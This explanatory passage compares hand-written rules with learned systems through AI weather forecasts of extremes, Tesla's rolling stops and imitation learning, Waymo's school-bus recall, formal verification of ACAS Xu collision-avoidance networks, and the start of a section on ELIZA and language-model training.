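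Researchers call this carry-over *translocation*, and it may explain the successful forecasts of Dubai's rain in April 2024. About twice as much rain fell as in any event in the region's training data, yet *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and the AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead. The training data did include similar rain in wetter places. Judging whether a forecast goes beyond the training data therefore requires looking at weather worldwide, so local records are a somewhat ambiguous test.

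Better data can also help with strong storms. ERA5's coarse grid makes cyclones look weaker than they are. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network that was also trained on a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average a day or more ahead of those from leading operational models. The network had not trained on those storms, but most were probably no stronger than the strongest in the database.

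The temperature formula above still applies when the air reaches a record high, because physicists did not derive it from a list of past temperatures. It uses only the difference between neighbouring points, so it gives the same cooling of 0.06°C whether the air is at 25°C or 50°C. A network's response to a state hotter than any it trained on depends on its inductive bias.

But the IFS also needs parametrisations, which people tuned on past weather. These approximate processes such as how fast dry soil heats the air or how much cloud forms on a very hot afternoon, and the approximations may be poor in extreme conditions. Lang and Magnusson describe a hot spell in France on 30 April 2025 for which the IFS forecast was too cool even one day ahead, while the AIFS forecast was closer to the measured temperatures. ECMWF was still investigating the cause when they wrote. In London on 19 July 2022,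 the temperature exceeded every IFS ensemble forecast made 12 hours earlier.

KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, proposes adding simulated extremes to learned systems' training data as one remedy. The simulations could include heatwaves and storms that nobody has yet observed. If they come from physics-based models, the network would also learn any errors in how those models' parametrisations represent such weather, with no observations to correct them.

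## Driving: stopping at stop signs by rule and by imitation

People break traffic laws, so a network that learns to drive by copying them has less reliable examples than a network that learns to predict the weather from records of what the atmosphere did. US drivers must come to a complete stop at a stop sign, but many only slow down, look and roll through. Tesla's cars have done this too, first because programmers wrote a rule that allowed it, and later because a network learned it from video of human driving.

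Both times the software was what Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, or FSD. Despite the name, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla has since added "(Supervised)" to the name.

### The rolling stop as a rule

In October 2020 Tesla released a function called "rolling stop" to a limited group of customers who were testing FSD. It let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, without halting. Tesla later described the function to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), gives seven conditions for rolling:

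1. The function was on in the car's FSD settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

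Anyone who reads this list can predict most of what the car will do. It is harder to predict whether the fourth and fifth conditions will be met, because they depend on what the car detects, and Tesla already used neural networks for detection. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes software that combined the outputs of 48 of them. If those networks missed a cyclist behind a parked van, the rule let the car roll. The rule was hand-written but relied on learned features, unlike the early junk filters, which learned weights for hand-written features.

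Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then recalled all 53,822 cars that had the software. It knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Tesla disabled the function in its next wireless update, so owners didn't have to take their cars to a workshop. Everyone knew why the cars rolled through stop signs, and Tesla could prevent it by switching off one part of the program.

But this did not ensure that the cars would always stop. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD, and Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops among the reasons. The rolling-stop function was already off, but removing the rule that permitted rolling did not by itself forbid it, and some other part of the software was presumably responsible.

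### The same habit, learned

In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of the company's driving software. He said that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and that version 12 had "basically none of that". By his account, nobody had written code to make the car stop at stop signs or slow down for speed bumps. Instead, Tesla had trained a neural network on video from its customers' cars.

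Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, describes the car slowing for a stop sign at one junction, driving over the painted line and continuing without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was also in the car, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data come to a complete stop. This figure is Tesla's own and depends on how the company defines a complete stop. Elsewhere on the drive, the car nearly ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene.

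### Learning to drive by copying

*Imitation learning* means training a system to do what a person did in the same situation. In general it works like this:

1. Cars record video from their cameras, along with the driver's steering and speed.
2. People choose which recordings to use.
3. The network receives the video up to some moment and outputs a path and speed for the next few seconds.
4. The learning algorithm compares this output with what the driver actually did, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.
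5. Engineers test the trained network, look for faults, and return to the choice of recordings.

*Cars that learn from humans*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, reports that Tesla's project had analysed 10 million video frames by early 2023. Human labellers graded the clips, and an engineer said that Tesla trained only on those in which the driver had handled the situation well. Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do.

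A driver who rolls slowly through an empty junction could easily earn a good grade. Some labellers may even have been told to ignore certain rules. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarises a Business Insider report based on interviews with 17 current and former employees. One former worker thought the car was meant to drive like a human rather than a rule-following robot.

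Suppose every driver either halts or crosses the line at 3 miles per hour, and nothing in the video distinguishes the two groups. A network trained on squared error predicts the average speed of all the drivers, just as the weather network forecast a medium wind for two towns. A network that assigns a probability to each option and picks the most likely one does what most drivers did.

| Share of examples with a full stop | Speed if the network predicts the average | Speed if it takes the likeliest option |
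|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.99 mph | 3 mph |
| 60% | 1.2 mph | 0 |
| 90% | 0.3 mph | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With Tesla's figure of 0.5%, both networks roll through the sign. The objective measures agreement with the drivers, not obedience to the law, so the learning algorithm has not failed. The first network still creeps forward even when 90% of its examples are full stops, so removing most of the bad examples may not be enough.

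A system that copies good drivers also learns little about correcting mistakes, because good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb and recordings of them contain few examples of how to get back. Dean Pomerleau noticed this around 1990 with a van that learned to steer from a person. He altered the camera pictures so that the van appeared to be off-centre, and paired them with the steering that would bring it back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) showed that the errors of a copying system can grow with the square of the number of decisions.

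For example, suppose a network makes a mistake once in 1,000 decisions and cannot recover, so every later decision is also bad. On average, it would make about 5 bad decisions over 100 and about 19 over 200. If it always recovered at once, it would average 0.1 and 0.2. ECMWF's engineers dealt with a similar problem by training their weather network on its own forecasts. For a car, selecting only clips of good driving could make the problem worse by removing the recoveries along with the mistakes.

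### Correcting a learned stop

Musk said that Tesla had trained version 12 to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. A network has no rolling-stop function to disable, so the engineers have to change its training data. If Elluswamy's figure is right, collecting 10,000 full stops takes about 2 million passes through intersections with stop signs.

Those 10,000 examples may also be the wrong ones. Drivers probably halt most often when another car is crossing, so a network could learn from them to wait for the other car and still roll through empty junctions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) discusses this kind of error. In its illustration, a network that can see the brake light on the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, although the light only comes on because the driver is braking. To avoid this at stop signs, Tesla would need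 examples of full stops at empty junctions, which are presumably the rarest kind of stop.

Retraining can also change other behaviour, as it did in the junk filter. A car that has learned to stop more often might hesitate at junctions without a sign, so engineers have to test much more than how it behaves at stop signs after each change.

Tesla had used a similar cycle to improve detection of stop signs partly hidden by leaves. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how the engineers trained a rough detector on the few examples they had and sent it to customers' cars to find similar pictures. The cars sent back tens of thousands, and the engineers retrained the main system on them. This worked well because everyone agreed on which pictures showed stop signs. Drivers' behavior at stop signs is a less reliable source of examples, because most drivers don't stop completely.

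A written check on the network's output would be more direct. Code could refuse to let the car cross the line until its speed had reached zero. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a car in which one network planned the route and a small layer of rules enforced limits, such as a minimum distance from a red light. Like the bounds on rainfall, such a limit holds for any weights, provided the car detects the light. (Engineers can sometimes prove a limit on the network itself, as they have tried to do in aircraft collision avoidance.)

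The public does not know whether Tesla uses such checks. The release notes for version 12, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, name only the "city-streets driving stack" as replaced by the network. They do not specify how much written code still handles motorways or checks the network's plans. The regulator NHTSA asked Tesla in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) how FSD works, including a feature called "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control". Outsiders may not learn much from the reply. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* notes that nearly all of the 55 documents NHTSA had posted in another FSD investigation were either blacked out or were Tesla's requests to have material blacked out.

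In *Article 39*, which concerns approval in Europe, Tesla calls FSD "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because its network learned from people. This argument is only partly convincing, because a regulation can require a car to stop without specifying how the software decides to do so, and anyone at the roadside can check whether the car stopped. Tesla also complains that the rules forbid some safe manoeuvres the network has learned, but this could be true of any driving system.

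### Situations that nobody listed

The old function also shows why Tesla wanted fewer rules. A single exception to the stop-sign rule needed seven conditions. Programmers also have to consider a stop sign held by a crossing guard, one lying on the back of a lorry, and a junction where a police officer is waving cars through. Ten yes-or-no conditions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow over a million. One rule can cover many combinations, but someone still has to find the combinations where two rules conflict.

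A trained network can respond to a situation that nobody listed, if it is similar enough to those in the training data. On Musk's drive, the car waited at a roundabout for two approaching cars and then went on, although he said that no code mentioned roundabouts. This shows that the method can work, but one drive is little evidence of how often it does. Tesla's internal results could settle that, but Fortune (2025) noted that the company had never released them.

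Regulators have collected reports of failures in both ordinary and unusual situations. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents and 23 injuries, and the most common complaints were that cars drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Some cars seem to have stopped fully at a red light and then driven on before it changed. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the fault may have been repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since addressed it there.

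These were allegations and reports, not findings of a defect. The investigation also covers every version of FSD, so it does not separate the network's mistakes from those of older code. It was still open in March 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

That month NHTSA also intensified its investigation of 3.2 million cars over how FSD performs in fog, glare and dust. It was examining nine crashes in which the software had not promptly warned the driver that the cameras were failing to detect hazards. Tesla said that newer software would have prevented three of them. Drivers can compensate for the system's weakness in fog only if they know when the cameras are failing.

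Some of Tesla's newest cars, the Cybercabs, have no steering wheel or pedals, so they cannot rely on a driver. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla put a few into commercial service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. NHTSA is checking how Tesla certified them. In October it began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. The evidence so far is three video links, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) leaves open whether a full investigation will follow.

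### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, describes a system in which trained networks propose a path and a separate layer checks that the path is safe. But Waymo's cars had trouble with another kind of stop sign, the folding arm on the side of a school bus.

US drivers generally have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after slowing or stopping for such buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars' software had long included a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", including buses. A new version changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new version could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and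 move the car on to clear the road.

Neither part was obviously wrong on its own. Getting out of a bus's way is usually sensible, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed. Waymo does not say whether a network made those predictions, so we can't tell whether this was a failure of learning. Either way, the incident shows that two parts of a program can affect each other in ways its designers did not expect, even when they know what each part is for.

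Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the bus. In December Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

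The violations continued after the update, with Austin's school district pointing to at least three, the Washington Times (2025) reported. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the district had counted 23 in total and Atlanta's schools nine. Waymo said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so the failures were probably a small share. Austin had asked Waymo to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, which would have prevented violations at those hours whatever the software did, but Waymo declined.

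One of the later cases happened because a person overruled a correct stop, which the November correction could not have prevented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other cars passed the same bus, so a network that copied the traffic there would have learned to pass it too.

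Waymo has also recalled its software over rarer situations. Its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, May 2026), and they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed (NHTSA, June 2026). Waymo was still developing the remedies when NHTSA sent the two recall notices.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the school-bus update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, though school was out for part of that time and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. NHTSA has yet to establish how many of the later incidents came from the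 original fault and how many from other causes, such as the wrong answer from Michigan.

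## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a network will do

An aircraft's collision avoidance system can work from a few numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, whereas a driverless car has to interpret camera pictures. With so few inputs, engineers can go beyond testing and try to prove what the system will do for every input in a chosen range. They have built these systems in three forms: hand-written rules, a table that a computer calculated from people's assumptions, and neural networks trained to reproduce that table.

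### From rules to a table

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, entered service in 1993, and regulators require it on all large commercial aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS announces an instruction to the pilots, such as to climb or descend. Engineers wrote its logic by hand. A central calculation divides the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed, so two aircraft that are 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 30 seconds left. Other rules choose between climbing and descending, or reverse an instruction that is not working.

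Such rules are hard to get right, partly because sensors are imprecise and pilots vary in how they respond, as Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Suppose TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, but both climb. The aircraft then chase each other upwards until TCAS reverses one of the instructions. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a 2004 proposal to change the reversal logic after European reports of weaknesses when one aircraft ignored its instruction. The laboratory and a US government test centre were responsible for evaluating the change. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, writes in its guide to TCAS that version 7.1 improves reversals in vertical chases. That version also replaced the announcement "Adjust Vertical Speed,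 Adjust" with the clearer "Level-Off, Level-Off". So engineers could find and rewrite a faulty rule, but after decades of additions the logic as a whole had become hard to revise.

The FAA therefore led the development of a replacement, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), whose designers do not write instructions for particular encounters. They write a model that gives the probability of moving from each situation to the next, and a set of costs for collisions, alerts and reversed instructions. A procedure called *dynamic programming* then calculates, for every situation,

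expected cost of an action = its immediate cost + average cost of the situations that may follow

and picks the action with the lowest result. It works backwards from the end of the encounter, much as a chess program works backwards from the last positions of its search. But it averages over what may happen, whereas the chess program assumes the opponent's best reply.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an instruction to turn carries a penalty of 10. If flying straight has a collision risk of 1 in 500, its expected penalty is 20. If turning reduces the risk to 1 in 5,000, its expected penalty is 10 + 2 = 12, so the system should advise a turn. Doubling the penalty for a turn instruction would raise the expected penalty of turning to 22, which is more than 20, so the system should give no instruction. By changing one number, the designers can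 change the advice in many situations at once, including some they weren't thinking about.

ACAS X falls between a hand-written program and a learned system. Its advice follows from assumptions that people wrote down, but nobody wrote the advice itself, and no algorithm learned it from records of flights. Anyone can look up what ACAS X advises in a given situation.

### Compressing the table

The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can advise turns. It chooses between "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn left or right. Its table uses seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice.

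*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned-out version still had 120 million situations with five scores each, and those 600 million numbers need over 2 gigabytes. Modern computers can easily hold that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and the older hardware needed a version smaller than about 120 megabytes. A network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes.

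Ordinary squared error was a poor objective for training the network. Suppose the table scores a left turn at 10.0 and flying on at 10.4, where lower is better. A network that outputs 10.3 and 10.1 is wrong by only 0.3 on each, yet it recommends flying on. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised an error more heavily if it made the best action look worse or another action look better. The share of the table's turn recommendations that the network reproduced rose from 72–74% to 90–94%.

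In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had about 1.3 near collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.5 for the table. It could improve on the table it was copying because its output changes smoothly between situations, while the table uses the scores of the nearest stored situation. But the network was 50 times slower, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one has to run at a time.

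The small networks were fast enough but initially had about 25% more near collisions than an updated version of the table. This was partly because a penalty in the table made scores jump suddenly, and small networks reproduce such jumps badly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and used a hand-written formula to add it to the network's output, much like the last step ECMWF's engineers wrote for rainfall. The table's designers had also written rules that adjust its scores during flight, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. These adjustments had much less effect on the networks until the researchers included them in training. The final networks had slightly fewer near collisions than the table (1.45 per 10,000 against 1.47) but reversed their advice more often (in 3.1% of encounters against 2.7%).

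A program can check a table by going through every entry. A network also produces an output for every point between the entries, and even 10 million simulated encounters leave nearly all of those points untested. One way to avoid this problem is to compress the table without learning. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, a 2026 paper, proposes storing it as a series of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches share the same storage. Another way is to prove properties of the network.

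### Searching for an input that breaks a rule

*Formal verification* of a network starts with a property, such as "if the other aircraft is far away, do not advise a strong turn". The first half limits the inputs and the second half limits the outputs. A program called a verifier then searches for an input that satisfies the first half and violates the second. Any such input is a counterexample. If the verifier can show that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the range, including untested ones.

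The networks for ACAS Xu consist of weighted sums and *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, x). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two such units:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to show whether the property holds, because it ignores the fact that the two terms cannot both be 1. The verifier can split the problem on the sign of x. If x is 0 or more, the second term is 0 and y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and y = −x, which also lies between 0 and 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the property holds.

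Within each case the network is a weighted sum, which is easy to handle, but there can be too many cases to check one by one. Each ReLU can be on or off, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### The Reluplex study

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided most of these cases. Its verifier extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input while it searches for a solution.

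In the small network above, suppose the question is whether y can reach 0.5. The verifier starts with every number at 0 and sets y to 0.5, so one of the terms, say the first, must also be 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, which is inconsistent with its output, so the verifier raises the input, and with it x, to 0.5. The other unit now receives −0.5 and outputs 0. All the numbers are now consistent, so the verifier has shown that y can reach 0.5 without splitting any units. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only after five failed repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of each unit. If a unit's input must lie between 0.2 and 3, for example, the unit is always on and doesn't need to be split. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

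The researchers applied this to an early version of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers and was roughly ten times the size of the largest networks that earlier methods could verify. They tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower aircraft: "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
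| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never rated worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower aircraft straight ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Aircraft near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
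| 6. Aircraft far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Aircraft nearby, previous advice weak right: strong left turn | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Aircraft far away, previous advice strong left: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

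The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, in which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Since retraining changes the weights, anyone relying on the other proofs for that network has to run them again.

Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable in this case. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the other aircraft is far away. A violated property can therefore mean that people specified something they didn't require.

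The proved properties are also narrower than their descriptions. In property 3, "straight ahead" means between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of the nose, with the two aircraft flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. The proof rules out an absurd output, but at those speeds the aircraft close the gap in less than a second, so a warning would come too late to help.

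Reluplex could also prove that small changes to an input leave the advice unchanged, which rules out adversarial examples near that input. The time this took depended heavily on the size of the changes. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. For another, Reluplex proved that changes of up to 0.025 would not alter the advice, but found a change within 0.05 that did.

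To save time, Katz and colleagues ran their verifier with ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. They measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they warn that this does not strictly guarantee a correct result.

### Why verification is hard

The same paper proves that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one may be slow. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a violation of a property is in NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked by running it through the network. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a quick method for solving it would lead to quick methods for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that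 one exists.

To show this, Katz and colleagues translated a known NP-complete problem, called 3-SAT, into networks. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not C" becomes 1 − C, and one ReLU can compute a whole condition:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 − 1 = 0 if all three parts are 0, and 1 if one or more of them is 1. The results for n conditions add up to n only if every condition holds. A few extra units rule out inputs such as 0.5. A quick way to find out whether a network's output can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

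This describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. For property 1, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits across all the networks, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. But no verifier is likely to be fast on every network, and adding units can make verification much harder.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The verifier α,β-CROWN won both times. It computes quick bounds for the whole network on a graphics processor and splits the problem only where the bounds are too loose. The ACAS Xu networks are still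 among the tests, but verifiers now get 116 seconds for each property. Some of these properties originally took days to check.

| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| One ACAS Xu network | about 13,000 | The ten properties above |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a given picture do not change its category |
| Classifiers for a set of 200 categories | 3.6 million | The same |
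| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the category |

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Changing a single pixel leaves most of the on-or-off choices in VGG-16 settled, so checking the effect of that change may be easier than checking a much smaller network over a wide range of inputs. The vision transformers have few parameters because their designers kept them small enough to verify, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The largest DINOv3 network has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Large language models can have hundreds of billions.

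Training can make a network easier to verify, but less accurate. One set of tests used networks trained for this purpose on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. The more accurate of the two networks that Kaulen trained with the standard design classified 83.5% of pictures correctly. For 66.0%, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 would alter the answer. With changes of up to 8 levels, the two figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks are more accurate on unaltered pictures but come with no such proof. Even on the specially trained networks, about 5% of 60,000 verification attempts exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds.

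Verifiers are programs too and can have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Some of its test networks encode 3-SAT problems, as in the proof that verification is hard, and the organisers can catch faulty verifiers because they already know the answers. This precaution seems wise, since the 2026 runner-up was a verifier that its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool.

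### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof about a network covers only the properties that someone has stated precisely. Stating them is fairly easy for ACAS Xu, because "the other aircraft is more than 12,000 feet away" is a condition on one input. No such condition on pixels picks out the pictures that contain a pedestrian, who may be carrying an umbrella, pushing a bicycle or standing half behind a van. If someone could write one, there would be little need to train a network to recognise pedestrians.

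Verifiers of image networks therefore mostly prove that small changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer. The competition's traffic sign test uses nine photographs and allows each pixel to change by up to 15 brightness levels. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle.

Some researchers replace the missing definition with a second network. In one test, a trained generator turns five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle, into a picture of the vehicle, and the network being tested estimates the distance from the picture. A verifier can then examine a range of distances at once. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and nobody has proved that these include every real view of a vehicle. A test for medical chatbots has a similar gap. It represents the possible rewordings of a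 question as a box around some reworded examples, and other rewordings may fall outside it.

Even with clear inputs, proving a property of a network's advice does not prove that following the advice will prevent a collision. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues identified the positions from which ACAS X's advice is safe, and proved it under precise assumptions about the aircraft. Katz and colleagues suggested combining such a proof with their own to show that following a network's advice prevents a collision. The result would still depend on pilots and aircraft behaving as assumed, and TCAS had trouble with reversals when they did not.

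### Certifying learned components

Aviation engineers normally show that software is safe by tracing each requirement to the lines of code that meet it. A network has no line of code for "turn right if an aircraft approaches from the left". Engineers can instead prove that the network meets a requirement if they can state that requirement exactly, but regulators also need a way to assess the training data and the requirements that can't be stated exactly.

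SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in aviation in 2019. Its statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), outlines what a standard for machine learning would need. EUROCAE's page on the project attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. This is misleading for networks like those for ACAS Xu, which always give the same output for the same input once trained.

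The committee's planned standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's own project list gave a target of 31 December 2026. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued non-binding guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not for more autonomous systems.

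## Language models: abilities learned from text, and attempts to change them

Aircraft engineers can state exactly what a network should do when another aircraft approaches from the left, but nobody can state most requirements for a good conversation that exactly. Programmers have still written conversation programs by hand. The best known is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on *language models*, which are neural networks trained to predict text. The models get most of their abilities from that training, and their makers then try to change how the models behave.

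### A conversation by rule

ELIZA looks for keywords in what the user types. Each keyword has one or more patterns, and each pattern has one or more templates for a reply. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, gives this pattern as an example:

(0 YOU 0 ME)

It goes with this template:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

A 0 stands for any number of words, and the 3 stands for the third part of the user's sentence. The pattern splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The third part is "hate", so ELIZA replies "What makes you think I hate you".

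Anyone can work out the rule's mistakes in the same way. "Thank you for calling me" also fits the pattern, and its third part is "for calling". Unless another rule took precedence, ELIZA would reply "What makes you think I for calling you". A programmer could prevent this by making "thank" a keyword with a higher rank than "you", because ELIZA uses the highest-ranked keyword it finds.

Some replies also depend on what the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", which contains no keyword, and ELIZA responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. When she mentioned him twelve messages earlier, ELIZA stored a reworded version of her sentence to use when it found no keyword. The question seems thoughtful because it refers back to that message.

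Weizenbaum kept the rules in a separate *script*, which he called data rather than part of the program. Replacing the script changed the conversation, and there were scripts in English, Welsh and German. But people wrote every line of them, so ELIZA was still a hand-written program. Its main script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist who hears about a boat trip can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant. Users read understanding into the replies that the program didn't have.

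### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Strictly, it predicts *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Nobody has to label the training text, because the next word is already there. The nine-word sentence "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" gives eight examples of a beginning and the word that followed it.

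For each example, the cost is

cost = −log p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came. If the network gave "rude" a probability of 0.25, the cost is 1.39. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is 0. This is the junk filter's objective with the sign reversed, applied to tens of thousands of possible words instead of two labels. The correction has the same form too. Training raises the score of the word that came in proportion to 1 − p, and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its own probability.

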